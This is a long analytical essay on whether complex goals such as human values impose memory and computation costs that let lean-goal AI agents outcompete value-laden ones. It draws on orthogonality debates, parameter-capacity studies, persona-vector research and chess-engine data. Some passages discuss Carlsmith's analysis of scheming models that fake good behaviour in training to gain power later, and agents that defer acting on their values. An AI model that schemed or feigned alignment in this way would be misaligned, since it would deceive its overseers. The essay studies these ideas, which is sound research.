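# The cost of holding complex goals, and whether competition selects for simple ones

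## The argument that complex goals are a competitive burden

Any agent that pursues a goal, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, has to keep some record of the goal and consult it when choosing what to do, and both take resources. Theorists of artificial intelligence have mostly treated this as a side condition, because they were mainly concerned with whether a very intelligent machine could have any goal, including a pointless or harmful one. A further argument starts from this condition. Suppose two machines are equally well built, but one has a single simple goal and the other has something like human values. The first has less to store and consult. If the two compete for long enough, that saving might decide which one survives.

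A lean goal takes little memory to store and little computation to check. A rich goal has many parts, conditions and exceptions, and human values are the standard example. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through thought experiments from moral philosophy and findings from psychology and neuroeconomics, and concluded that human values are complex and difficult to specify. (Difficult to specify is not quite the same as expensive to hold. People carry around values that nobody has managed to write down.)

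### Intelligence, final goals and the orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used "intelligence" fairly narrowly, to mean skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. A very intelligent agent in this sense can still want things that nobody would call reasonable. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, preferred "efficiency", meaning the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. Armstrong's term suits this question better, since any harm from a complex goal would come from using up limited resources.

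A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step toward another goal, as making money is for most people. It is hard to decide whether a system has goals, so Armstrong settled for an informal test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, a machine that ends up making ice cream under all circumstances has making ice cream among its goals.

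Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that roughly any level of intelligence can be combined with roughly any final goal. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky separated a weak form from a strong one. The weak form says that for any goal an agent could feasibly work towards, a highly intelligent agent that pursues it is possible. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. The goal makes the agent harder to build only to the extent that it is hard to work out which actions would achieve the goal. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip that humans make. Humans would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips should be able to plan at least as well.

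*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, grants that a brilliant paperclip-maker is logically possible but denies that one would survive training, self-modification and competition. Orthogonality could be true of possible minds and still be a poor guide to which minds last.

The case against rich goals, which might be called the overhead argument, starts from the exception for tractability. Yudkowsky's example of an intractable goal uses SHA512, a hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed-length string with no usable pattern. The goal is to make the hash of the universe's digitised quantum state equal zero as often as possible. No payment from aliens would help anyone work out how to do this. The strong form therefore already allows some goals to be harder to pursue than others. A defender of the overhead argument can accept it in full and still hold that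 human values are a little harder to act on than the goal of maximising paperclips.

Yudkowsky's exception, however, covers only the search for outward actions that achieve the goal. If agents with certain goals had special trouble keeping those goals, or building successors that shared them, he would count that as evidence against orthogonality. So if complex goals are harder to protect from corruption, that is a problem for the strong form of the thesis.

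Bostrom and Armstrong also allowed for the argument. Bostrom noted that a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complex motivations, and that an agent also needs processing power to connect its motivations to its decisions. Armstrong restricted his version of the thesis to goals "of feasible complexity", ruling out a goal whose description fills five planets' worth of material and a goal that takes the agent twenty years each time it checks what the goal is. Nobody disputes those cases. The dispute is about far less demanding goals, which use a small share of the agent's resources and don't cripple it.

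Bostrom described how an agent might delete part of its own goal even without competitors. If storing or processing a clause takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that the clause will ever make a difference, the agent has a reason to delete it. But the agent would make that choice by its present goal, so it would presumably weigh the stakes as well as the chance, and keep a rule against catastrophe that it expects to need once in a thousand years. Under competition, though, a rival gains from the agent's overhead no matter how important the clause is.

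Jessica Taylor, a critic of the strong form, has given it a reading that one could in principle measure. For an agent with a given level of intelligence and a given goal:

code length of agent ≈ code length of intelligence + code length of goal + a constant

Code length here is the number of bits in the program that specifies the thing, and the constant covers whatever joins the two parts. On this reading, a richer goal lengthens the agent only by the length of the extra goal, which is one way to measure the burden. This measure covers only storage. The equation leaves open how much computation a goal requires once the agent is running, since even a ten-line program can run for a century.

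Taylor herself thinks the sum is wrong. Values that reuse parts the mind already has take fewer extra bits to describe, so some combinations of mind and goal are simpler to describe than others. That counts against strong orthogonality, but it also weakens the overhead argument, because an agent that already has to understand people to predict them may need few additional bits to care about them.

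### Two agents and five premises

Two hypothetical AI agents, L and R, run on identical hardware and have 10^12 parameters each. L (for lean) pursues one simple quantity, while R (for rich) also holds a code of values that takes up 200 kilobytes, about as much plain text as a short book. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets them by running the network on very large amounts of data and adjusting them to reduce its errors. Developers then shape the trained network's behavior in post-training, where they do much of the work of giving it values.

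Yudkowsky argues that a machine that wants only paperclips would still study physics, because physics helps it make them. He is answering an older objection that such a machine would have no curiosity and so might neglect physics and fall behind, which would make L weaker than R. He replies that anyone who makes this objection claims to know a better plan for producing paperclips than the machine does, and a competent machine would know that plan too. This removes a supposed handicap from L but gives it no advantage, since R can also see that physics helps. Any advantage L gets from having a lean goal must come from what L saves.

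The overhead argument then runs as follows:

1. Representing and checking a goal uses resources.
2. Richer goals use more resources than leaner ones.
3. The agent would otherwise turn those resources into capability.
4. Competition rewards capability.
5. The difference is large enough, and lasts long enough, to decide who survives.

So lean goals win.

Premise 1 is close to certain as a matter of physics, but how much memory and computation a goal uses is an open question. The natural test is to compare an agent with and without its goal and measure the difference. If R's code of values draws on knowledge that R needs for other work, removing those values would free very little.

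Testing premise 2 requires comparing agents with different goals but equal capability. Two arguments count against the premise. Armstrong suggested that the goals of two agents could be merged into a single system, probably with no loss of efficiency, because committees of two can work very well. This is only an analogy, and experience with committees may give reason to doubt it. *No Strong Orthogonality* describes a "compute penalty" for a dumb goal. A machine devoted to paperclips has to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its picture of physics changes, and has to keep translating between the two. Rivals whose goals fit the new picture directly would skip that work. If this is right, a goal that looks simple can take more computation to pursue than one that looks complex. The essay doesn't measure the penalty, so for now the argument is only a reason to check premise 2.

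Whether L could do anything useful with the savings (premise 3) depends on how much an extra unit of memory or computation would improve its performance. The relevant evidence is the curves that relate a model's size and training computation to its performance. An agent loses nothing by storing values in memory it would not otherwise have used.

For premise 4 one wants records of who actually won: species, firms, and eventually AI systems. *No Strong Orthogonality* lists results that would count against its own selection argument, among them agents that optimise for intelligence routinely losing to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments. It also concedes that a single agent might win early and freeze everybody else out, after which capability would earn much less than before. (The essay's reply is that holding such a position for ever would itself be a very demanding intellectual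 task.)

The argument depends mostly on premise 5. Premises 1 to 4 could all be true of a handicap of one part in a billion, which would be unlikely to decide a competition soon. The outcome depends on the overhead share (the fraction of an agent's resources used to store, check or instill its goal), how strongly competition selects against a loss of that size, and how long the competition lasts. Reasoning about possible minds cannot determine these quantities.

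### Four costs that are easy to add together

Suppose a café buys food only from farms that meet a long animal-welfare code, which the owner keeps in a binder. The storage cost is the shelf space the binder takes up. The checking cost is the minutes the buyer spends each week looking up suppliers, and the instilling cost is the few days it takes to teach the code to a new buyer. The restraint cost is what an agent forgoes by acting on its goal, which here is the money the café would save by buying cheaper eggs from a farm that fails the code.

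To use invented figures, the shelf space might be worth £1 a week, the checking £5, and the teaching £6 when spread over a year. The cheaper eggs would save £400 a week. Holding the values then costs the café £12 a week, and acting on them costs another £400. It would be correct to report that the café's values cost it £412 a week, but wrong to conclude from this that complicated values are ruinous to hold. A competitor who learned the whole binder and ignored it would still pay the £12 but would save the £400.

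The £400 also results from what the goal forbids, not from its complexity. If the binder were replaced with a single line, "no eggs from caged hens", the first three costs would almost disappear, but the restraint cost might stay the same. A very simple goal that forbids something lucrative can have a higher restraint cost than a very complex one that forbids only things nobody wanted to do.

The overhead argument is about the burden of storing, checking and instilling complex goals. Cases of restraint, such as an honest firm losing business to a crooked one, can make it seem stronger because the losses are familiar and can be large, but restraint is a separate burden. The phrase "alignment tax" makes the two easy to confuse because it covers any loss of performance, time or money from making an AI system act on intended values. A figure for the tax can therefore include losses from restraint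 as well as all three kinds of overhead. Anyone using such a figure to measure the burden of complexity has to subtract the losses from restraint first.

Restraint may also be the easiest burden for R to postpone. R could copy whatever L does to gain resources and apply its own values only when it eventually uses them, a policy called strategy stealing. This doesn't reduce the other three burdens, because R must still hold its values in the meantime.

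### Three things "simple" can mean

People who say that competition favours simple goals may mean goals that are short to describe, take little effort to check, or are close to what competition rewards. A few examples are enough to distinguish these meanings.

| Goal | Short to describe | Cheap to check | Close to what competition rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make the hash of the universe's quantum state zero | Yes | No | No |
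| Never send money to any of a million listed accounts | No | Yes | No |
| Compute as many decimals of pi as possible | Yes | Yes | No |
| Give every customer what that customer wants | No | No | Yes |

The hash goal fits into one sentence, but no agent could check its progress towards it, because it couldn't obtain the quantum state to be hashed. The list of accounts, at twenty characters an entry, takes up 20 megabytes, a hundred times the size of R's code, but with a proper index a computer can look up an account almost at once however long the list grows. A clause in R's code such as "be fair to everyone your decision affects" is seven words long and could take days of thought to apply. So the code's size of 200 kilobytes doesn't show how much work R must do to check its decisions against it, which depends on what the clauses require and how often they apply.

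Bostrom used computing the decimals of pi as an example of a goal that would probably be technically easier to build into a superintelligence than human welfare or moral goodness. He may well be right, but a machine that computes pi won't attract customers just because its goal was easy to instill. Complex goals can also be competitive. The wants of a million customers make a very long specification, and a firm that meets them tends to do well.

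A lean goal is simple in the first two senses, which are the ones the overhead argument relies on. Closeness to what competition rewards belongs to a separate argument about the content of goals, which could succeed even if storing and checking every goal took no resources. *No Strong Orthogonality* makes a version of that argument, with intelligence itself as the winning goal. L's one quantity is short to store and easy to check, but how close it is to what competition rewards depends on which quantity it is. If L wants decimals of pi, it has a restraint cost of its own, because it computes digits on hardware that a rival could use to grow.

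## How much memory a goal takes up

"Keep your promises" is a complete instruction to most adults, but someone who had never come across promising would need a long explanation first. The description length of a goal is the number of bits in its shortest specification, given what the agent already represents. The same goal can therefore be short for one agent and long for another. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the general definitions. The information content of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. If the program may also consult some reference θ, the measure becomes:

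K(x | θ) = length of the shortest program that outputs x with θ at hand

A program that prints x, the record of a million coin tosses, almost certainly can't be much shorter than a million bits. But if the program can read an archive θ that already contains the record, it only needs to specify the record's location, which might take a few dozen bits. For an agent, x is the goal and θ is everything else the agent knows.

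These lengths also depend on the programming language. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith notes that people often dismiss this because changing the language only adds a constant. He isn't sure when the constant matters. He often prefers to count the parameters a network uses to encode something, which he calls "parameter simplicity". This is also a better measure of how much memory a goal takes up, because L and R have a fixed number of parameters.

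### Definitions and pointers

An agent could store a goal as a self-contained definition. To value honesty this way, R would store a full account of assertion, belief and deception with its goals. Alternatively, R could store a pointer, a short reference to a concept already in its world model (its internal representation of how the world works). Any agent that deals with people has to predict when they will lie and how others will react, so it needs a concept of honesty whatever its goals are. The pointer only has to identify that concept as something to pursue.

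The idea comes from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who used a toy model in which an agent's complexity is the sum of the complexity of its world model, its procedure for choosing actions and its goal. Carlsmith tests the idea on two concepts, pleasure and *wabi-sabi*, the appreciation in Japanese aesthetics of imperfect and impermanent things. Using made-up figures, Carlsmith supposes that pleasure takes 23 parameters to represent and *wabi-sabi* takes 10,000, and that the world model works like a numbered database in which pleasure is entry 15 and *wabi-sabi* is entry 125,355. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this picture. An agent that had to define its goal from scratch would save 9,977 parameters by wanting pleasure instead of *wabi-sabi*. An agent that can point to an entry in its world model would save 13 bits, because it needs 4 bits to write 15 and 17 bits to write 125,355.

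A simpler goal saves little memory, even in an enormous database of concepts. An agent with 2^50 (about 10^15) concepts could give each one its own 50-bit label. If one parameter holds one bit, pointing at a typical concept takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing at the simplest one. Carlsmith calculates that this is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

A pointer saves memory only as long as the agent needs the concept for something else. Suppose L and R each lived alone on a lifeless asteroid, where L computed digits of pi and R lived by its code. L could delete everything it knew about people, but R would have to keep enough of that knowledge to understand its own values. All the memory used to store the concept would then count as part of what R's goal takes up. But agents that trade with people, persuade them or fight them need the concept anyway, and the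 argument from competition is mostly about those agents.

Pointers also leave out a lot of information. Suppose a widow asks R whether her late husband was to blame for the failure of his business, and he was. R has pointers to honesty and kindness, but they don't specify how much weight to give each. An agent with 100 values and a 16-bit weight for every pair of them would need 4,950 weights, or about 10 kilobytes. If the weights differed across 100 kinds of situation, they would take up about a megabyte, five times the size of R's code.

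Exceptions take up memory too. The agent also needs a way to extend its values to cases nobody has encountered, such as whether copying a person's mind counts as saving that person's life. Two agents could point to the same concept and agree on every familiar case, yet disagree about copying.

R could avoid much of this by pointing to something larger, such as "what thoughtful people would decide here". An agent that predicts people well already has some model of how they trade one value against another, so it would get many of the weights and exceptions with little extra memory. But it would have to work out the answer each time, which uses computation instead of memory, and it would inherit every mistake in that model. For example, *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) compared a language model's internal representations of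 the ten basic human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's taxonomy. Related values had similar representations, as the theory predicts, but so did some opposed ones, such as security and self-direction. A pointer into that model might not settle conflicts between those two values as people would.

### What a simpler goal would free

In Carlsmith's report, the claim that simple goals save useful memory is an argument about training. A model that encodes its algorithm in fewer parameters has more left for other uses, which probably helps it score better. Training would then tend to favour simpler algorithms, and perhaps simpler goals with them. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling of the reasons he considers for thinking that simplicity matters.

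He then estimates how much it matters. GPT-4 seems able to represent a very large number of human concepts with something like a trillion parameters. Assume that at most 1% of such a model goes to concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 of them. Each takes a million parameters at most:

(0.01 × 10^12) ÷ 10^4 = 10^6

Leaving honesty out of the goal therefore saves at most about a millionth of the model, even if the rival goal takes up a single parameter. Both inputs are guesses, though Carlsmith calls the result quite conservative. For comparison, Webster's unabridged dictionary has around 500,000 words. The bound also assumes that an agent without the goal doesn't need the concept. But a model that fakes good behaviour still has to know what its trainers count as honest, so it saves only the difference in size between the two goals' pointers. Carlsmith still thinks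 that scheming models can probably have simpler goals than well-behaved ones, other things equal, but he concludes that the difference "may be quite small".

Carlsmith adds two points that weaken the argument further. First, the agents in Hubinger's toy model differ only in their goals, but an agent that behaves well for ulterior reasons also has to work out when good behaviour serves its goals, and that reasoning may need extra parameters. L is in a similar position whenever it has to keep people's trust. Second, very strong selection for simple goals could give a model trained to collect gold coins the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal its world model could express. Carlsmith doubts that this would happen.

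Some writers on AI risk see a much larger gap between simple and complex goals. They argue that the core of an optimizer can be described briefly, as a search through possible actions for the one expected to produce the most of some quantity, which it then takes. Human values are overlapping and often conflicting drives, and even after long reflection nobody would expect them to fit on a few pages. These writers conclude that good values are a far more complex target than competence.

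This may be right, and it may well make good values hard to instill, which is these writers' main worry. But it compares values only with the basic algorithm for optimizing. A working agent also contains a world model, which is far larger than either. If L's goal took one kilobyte, R's would be 200 times as long, but both would be tiny compared with the 250 gigabytes of knowledge that a trillion parameters can hold at 2 bits each.

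The comparison also measures values from scratch, which ignores Taylor's point that a goal can reuse parts of the mind that holds it. A mind that thinks by building certain abstract structures and looking for analogies to them can state goals about those structures briefly. In the notation above:

K(agent) ≈ K(mind) + K(goal | mind)

The last term can be much smaller than K(goal). For R's values, it is probably small in a network that learned from a vast amount of human writing and large in a mind trained only on particle physics.

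### How many parameters values need

Several groups have measured how much information a network can store per parameter. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on biographies of many invented people, each with a birth date, a university, an employer and other details. Because they had drawn these facts at random, they knew how many bits a model needed to recall them. Sufficiently trained models of a wide range of sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter of knowledge that they could use to answer questions, not just repeat word for word. Reaching that rate required about 1,000 exposures to each fact in training. With 100 exposures, models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

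Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model could only know them by memorising them. They estimated that models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling each parameter's numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 bits to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not increase memory.

The rate varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for small networks that memorised random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that there is a fixed rate. A transformer, the standard design for language models, represents each word as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the transformer's width. They extensively tuned the training of very small transformers to find the narrowest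 one that could memorise a given set of facts perfectly. The number of facts a transformer could memorise grew exponentially with its width, much faster than the number of parameters in its layers. But they counted separately the table that holds a list of numbers for every name, which grows with the number of facts, and their largest set had 49,920 facts. If the result holds for large models, R's values would need even less room than the following figures suggest.

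R's code of 200 kilobytes is 1.6 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter it takes up:

1.6 × 10^6 ÷ 2 = 8 × 10^5 parameters

This is 8 × 10^-7 of R's 10^12 parameters, or slightly less than one part in a million. L could use the same space to store another short book's worth of facts. At that rate, a trillion parameters hold about 1.25 million such books. The megabyte of weights imagined above would take about 4 million parameters, or four parts in a million.

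Even if R's code is only a summary of human values, the part of those values that people inherit has to fit in the human genome. The genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits. This is a generous upper limit, because the genome holds the instructions for the rest of the body as well as whatever evolution put into people about pain, fairness or the care of children. At 2 bits per parameter, the entire genome takes 3 billion parameters, or 0.3% of R.

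| Storage rate (bits per parameter) | Setting | R's code | Whole human genome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 | Random strings | 0.00004% of R | 0.17% of R |
| 2 | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 0.00008% | 0.3% |
| 1 | Invented biographies, 100 exposures | 0.00016% | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | As above, with seven times as much junk text | 0.0032% | 12% |

The last row uses Allen-Zhu and Li's least favourable result. When only an eighth of the training text was useful and models saw each useful fact 100 times, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Using that rate overstates the room R's values need, because it includes all the room that junk takes up, but the code still needs only about three parts in 100,000. The genome needs 12%, which is not negligible, but this would require values to fill the entire genome and developers to train them in very badly. Allen-Zhu and Li also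 found that putting a marker in front of the useful text cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

A genome is a description that has to be interpreted by a living cell in a womb. An AI system without that machinery might need more bits than the genome holds to end up with the same inherited drives. So 0.3% is an upper limit on what the genome itself contains, and a rougher guide to what a machine would have to store.

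Neither figure covers values that people learn from culture. The genome doesn't contain views on copyright or queue-jumping. R's code may mention both, but it uses words such as "fair" and "consent" that its readers learned to apply elsewhere. As a rough figure for written culture, Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Storing 14 billion bits would take 7 billion parameters, or 0.7% of R. This isn't a true ceiling, because it leaves out novels, sermons, court rulings and everything nobody wrote down. L also needs most of this knowledge to deal with people, so removing R's values wouldn't free the space.

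### What researchers find inside language models

These estimates assume that values take up space at the same rate as facts. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have looked for values and character traits more directly. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A trait often corresponds to a direction in this space, and the farther the point lies along that direction, the stronger the trait. *Persona vectors* (2025) identified such directions for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and used them to monitor and control a model's character.

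Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for Schwartz's ten values, which include benevolence, power and tradition. They collected a model's replies to thousands of real user questions, separated those that expressed a given value from those that didn't, and took the difference between the average activations of the two groups. When they added this difference to the model's activations while it filled in a questionnaire about values, its score on the target value rose by about two points on a six-point scale. In one of their models, which has about 7 billion parameters, the difference for each value consists of 3,584 numbers, about half a millionth of the parameter count.

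Character as a whole also seems to vary along fairly few dimensions, but to involve a substantial part of a model's activity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded a direction in the models' activations for each role. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The dimensions of this role space also accounted for 19% to 34% of all the variation in the models' activations during ordinary conversations.

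A different method gives a much larger count. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, searched for the weights that matter most to each of several personality types and switched off the others. For opposite types, such as introvert and extrovert, the sets of weights they kept differed by 0.75% to 1.34% on average. In a model with 13 billion parameters, this is very roughly 100 to 170 million weights, over a hundred times the estimate for R's whole code. The two numbers measure different things, though, because a weight that matters more to one personality than to another may also have many other functions, and we can't infer from its place in the set how many bits of personality it holds. The method also failed to separate some types.

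Work on how traits arise in training fits the picture of pointers rather well. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy at many stages of training. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and these early directions could still steer the finished assistant. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same dimensions of character in a model before and after post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them. If so, developers who give a model its values are largely selecting from what it already learned in order to predict text. That selection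 takes few bits, though refining the chosen character may take more.

The size of a direction doesn't show how much memory the values themselves take up. A café owner can tell a new buyer to follow the animal-welfare code in five or six words, even though the code fills a binder. Similarly, 3,584 numbers may be enough to make a model act more benevolently because billions of other parameters already determine what benevolence involves in each situation. Han and colleagues found a hint of this when they added one part of their directions, which strengthened the model's tendency to follow instructions. It helped on tasks the model could already do, but hardly at all on tasks beyond its abilities.

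A direction is also not a complete record of a trait. The earliest directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted worked even though their similarity to the final ones was only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical. As training went on, the directions also brought out different aspects of a trait. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) acknowledges that researchers don't know exactly why steering works. The effects of steering can also vary from one prompt to the next, and steering a model towards benevolence doesn't specify any exceptions.

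The overhead argument, however, depends on how much memory R would free by dropping its values. To measure this, researchers could remove a model's own commitment to honesty, leave intact its ability to tell when other people are lying, and count how many new facts it could then store. Steering a model or switching off some of its parameters doesn't measure the freed memory. If the parameters behind benevolence are mostly the ones R uses to understand benevolent people, L has to keep them too, and R's extra storage is close to the size of the pointers, weights and exceptions. If R instead holds a second copy of these concepts, the extra storage is larger, though by Carlsmith's bound a thousand duplicated concepts would still take up no more than 0.1% of the model.

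## How much computation it takes to check a goal while deciding

Values that fill less than a millionth of R's memory could still slow R down a great deal if R had to consult them thousands of times per decision. The size of the slowdown depends on how R makes decisions.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose agents L and R run rival parcel companies, and each has an hour of computing time to plan the next day's deliveries. L wants to deliver as many parcels as possible. R wants that too, but it also cares about tired drivers, honest delivery estimates and noise outside hospitals. Each agent generates a plan, predicts its results, and scores them against its goal. It keeps the plan if the score is the best so far, then generates another. When the hour is up, it carries out the best plan.

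Let B be the computing budget, c the cost of generating a plan and predicting its results, and v the cost of scoring those results. The number of plans the agent considers is:

n = B ÷ (c + v)

L only has to count parcels, so its v is close to zero and it considers about B ÷ c plans. If scoring a plan takes R a twentieth as much computation as generating it and predicting its results (v = 0.05c), R considers 4.8% fewer plans than L. If scoring takes as much computation as generating and predicting combined (v = c), R considers half as many plans as L, a loss of one doubling of search.

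L's scoring won't always take so little computation, because a goal with a short description can still be hard to check, as the hash goal is. R's disadvantage depends on the difference in v between the two agents. If v were 0.5c for L and 0.55c for R, R would consider only 3.2% fewer plans than L.

R's performance also falls by a smaller percentage than the number of plans it considers, as long as each extra plan helps less than the one before. Suppose the quality of plans follows a bell curve. The best of 1,000 random plans will on average be about 3.24 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the best of 500 will be about 3.04 better. Halving the number of plans therefore reduces R's advantage over a typical plan by only about 6%. With v = 0.05c, R considers about 952 plans and its advantage falls by less than half a percent.

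The 6% figure assumes a bell curve. In some fields, such as drug discovery or venture capital, a few ideas may be worth more than all the others together, and then halving the search can lose far more than 6%. The disadvantage is also larger in a race. If every plan has the same tiny chance of being a breakthrough and the first agent to find one takes the whole market, L would win two times out of three with v = c, and about 51% of the time with v = 0.05c.

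### Three ways to spend less on scoring

So far R has scored every plan in full, as a careful beginner might. After a few months, the café's buyer knows which farms meet the animal-welfare code, so she doesn't reread it before every order.

R can learn from its past decisions in much the same way. During training, R (or its developers) scores a large number of outcomes in full and adjusts the network so that it tends to produce the actions that scored well. The result is a policy, which maps a situation directly to an action. Alternatively, R can learn a value function, which estimates how well things will eventually turn out from a given situation, so that R doesn't have to predict everything that follows. With a good policy, R stops proposing plans that exhaust its drivers, and scoring no longer adds a separate v. R has done the scoring in advance and can spread that computation over every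 later decision.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has argued that this is why efficient agents are usually tied to particular goals. In the textbook design, an agent has a world model, a planner and a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes), each of which can be replaced separately, so a new goal needs only a new reward function. But planning from scratch at each step takes an enormous amount of computation, so developers train policies and value functions instead, and a policy that works well for one reward function may work very badly for another. Training can tie even the world model to the goal, because an agent that learns only from reward will tend to learn only the facts that affect its reward, and it can't recover the others later if its goal changes.

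Millidge therefore thinks that full flexibility takes a lot of computation, and that both people and modern AI systems fall somewhere between a fully interchangeable design and a fully specialised one. He limits the claim to agents that switch goals while running. Designers might still be able to build an efficient agent for any goal if they choose the goal first.

If Millidge is right, R can follow its values with little computation in familiar situations but will have to score plans explicitly in unfamiliar ones. L has the same problem. If customers began to care about reliability instead of speed, a policy that L had learned for delivering the most parcels could become a liability, and retraining it would take computation that a more flexible rival might not need. The argument also applies to an agent that postpones using its values altogether, because the habits it formed over years of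 learning to win might serve those values poorly.

Language models fit this picture only partly. They learn from text in which people pursue all sorts of aims, and changing a model's instructions is often enough to make it pursue a different aim quite competently. They are probably much less flexible about goals that hardly anyone has written about.

R can also screen plans cheaply and give a full score only to the most promising ones. If it fully scores 1% of its plans and v = c, the average cost per plan is c + 0.01c, so scoring adds about 1%, plus whatever the screen costs. The risk is that the screen makes mistakes. If R screens for the number of parcels delivered, its shortlist might consist entirely of plans that exhaust the drivers, and R would have to go further down the list. If one in ten of the top plans is acceptable, it will have to check about ten on average. (The parcels R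 gives up by choosing the tenth plan are a restraint cost, not a checking cost.)

Finally, R can skip scoring where every option serves its goal equally well. For example, its values probably don't matter when it chooses between two methods of compressing a file. If they matter in one decision in a hundred, and R fully scores 1% of the plans in those decisions, then a v as large as c adds 0.01% to R's computation on average. R still needs a way to recognise neutral choices, and some choices only look neutral, such as taking a shorter route that passes a hospital at night.

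### Slow judgement against fast search in chess

Chess programs provide unusually good measurements of how much performance suffers when a program searches less. A program searches through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores the positions it reaches. A more elaborate evaluation takes longer, so the program searches fewer positions in the same time. Programmers measure the effect on playing strength in Elo points, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, counting a draw as half a win.

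For a long time the fast searchers did best. At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle, which used special hardware to search faster, beat the more selective program Chaos in a playoff. One playoff is weak evidence, but for the next two decades programmers put most of their effort into faster and deeper search. *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) noted that either perfect knowledge or exhaustive search would be enough on its own. Practical programs have neither, so they need a mixture. The paper's experiments covered chess, Othello and checkers. Earlier results had suggested that each extra level of search depth improves chess programs by a constant amount, with no diminishing returns. Junghanns and Schaeffer argued that those results were misleading and came from peculiarities of chess and chess programs.

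Later measurements do show diminishing returns. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of test results for the strongest conventional chess program, includes older matches in which one side had eight times as long to think. The extra time added about 390 points when the other side had 10 seconds for the game (plus a little for each move), and 218 points when it had 60 seconds, or roughly 130 points per doubling in the short games and 73 in the longer ones. For small changes, each 1% of extra speed adds 2.1 points in short games and 1.43 in longer ones. A program with R's handicap of v = 0.05c would therefore lose about 10 points in short games and 7 in longer ones. Losing 7 points lowers an expected score of 50% to 49%.

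In August 2020 the developers of the chess engine Stockfish added a slower way to evaluate positions. The old evaluation combined chess concepts that experts had written by hand, while the new one, NNUE, was a small neural network trained on millions of positions. When Lichess, a free chess site, adopted the new version, its developers found that searching 2.25 million positions with the network took about as long as searching 4 million with the old evaluation, or about 78% longer per position. Yet Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that in tests with equal time for both sides, the slower version was about 90 rating points stronger.

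| | Handwritten evaluation | Neural evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions per second on one model of desktop processor | 2.30 million (July 2020) | 1.29 million (August 2023) |
| Positions in the same time on Lichess | 4 million | 2.25 million |
| Rating over 60,000 short games | Baseline | +93 |
| Rating over 40,000 somewhat longer games, eight processor threads | Baseline | +89 |

The gap grew as developers improved the network. By the time they removed the handwritten evaluation in August 2023, the handwritten version was about 250 points weaker, according to the Stockfish wiki as quoted in *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow*. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* describes a 600-game tournament in which an even slower program, Leela Chess Zero, finished narrowly ahead of the new Stockfish. Leela searched about a five-hundredth as many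 positions per second, although the margin was too small to mean much and Leela runs on different hardware.

A slower evaluation can weaken a program when games are short. When the developers later enlarged Stockfish's network, *Update NNUE architecture to SFNNv7 with larger L1 size of 2048* recorded a loss of rating points in short games because the program ran slower. In late 2025 they gave the network direct information about which pieces are under threat. A contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish TI is coming* (2025) pointed out that this slowed the program, so it needed enough time for the better evaluation to make up for the lost speed. Stockfish 18, which included the change, gained up to 46 rating points over its predecessor.

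Both evaluations served the same final goal, winning games under the same rules, and checking whether a game has been won is trivial. The network was better at estimating which positions lead to a win. This is evidence for spending computation on judging how well a plan will work, which L needs to do as much as R. It doesn't show that a richer final goal is worth the extra computation. A richer final goal for a chess program would be something like winning without sacrificing a knight. Checking that condition would take time, and checking it better would not help the program win more games.

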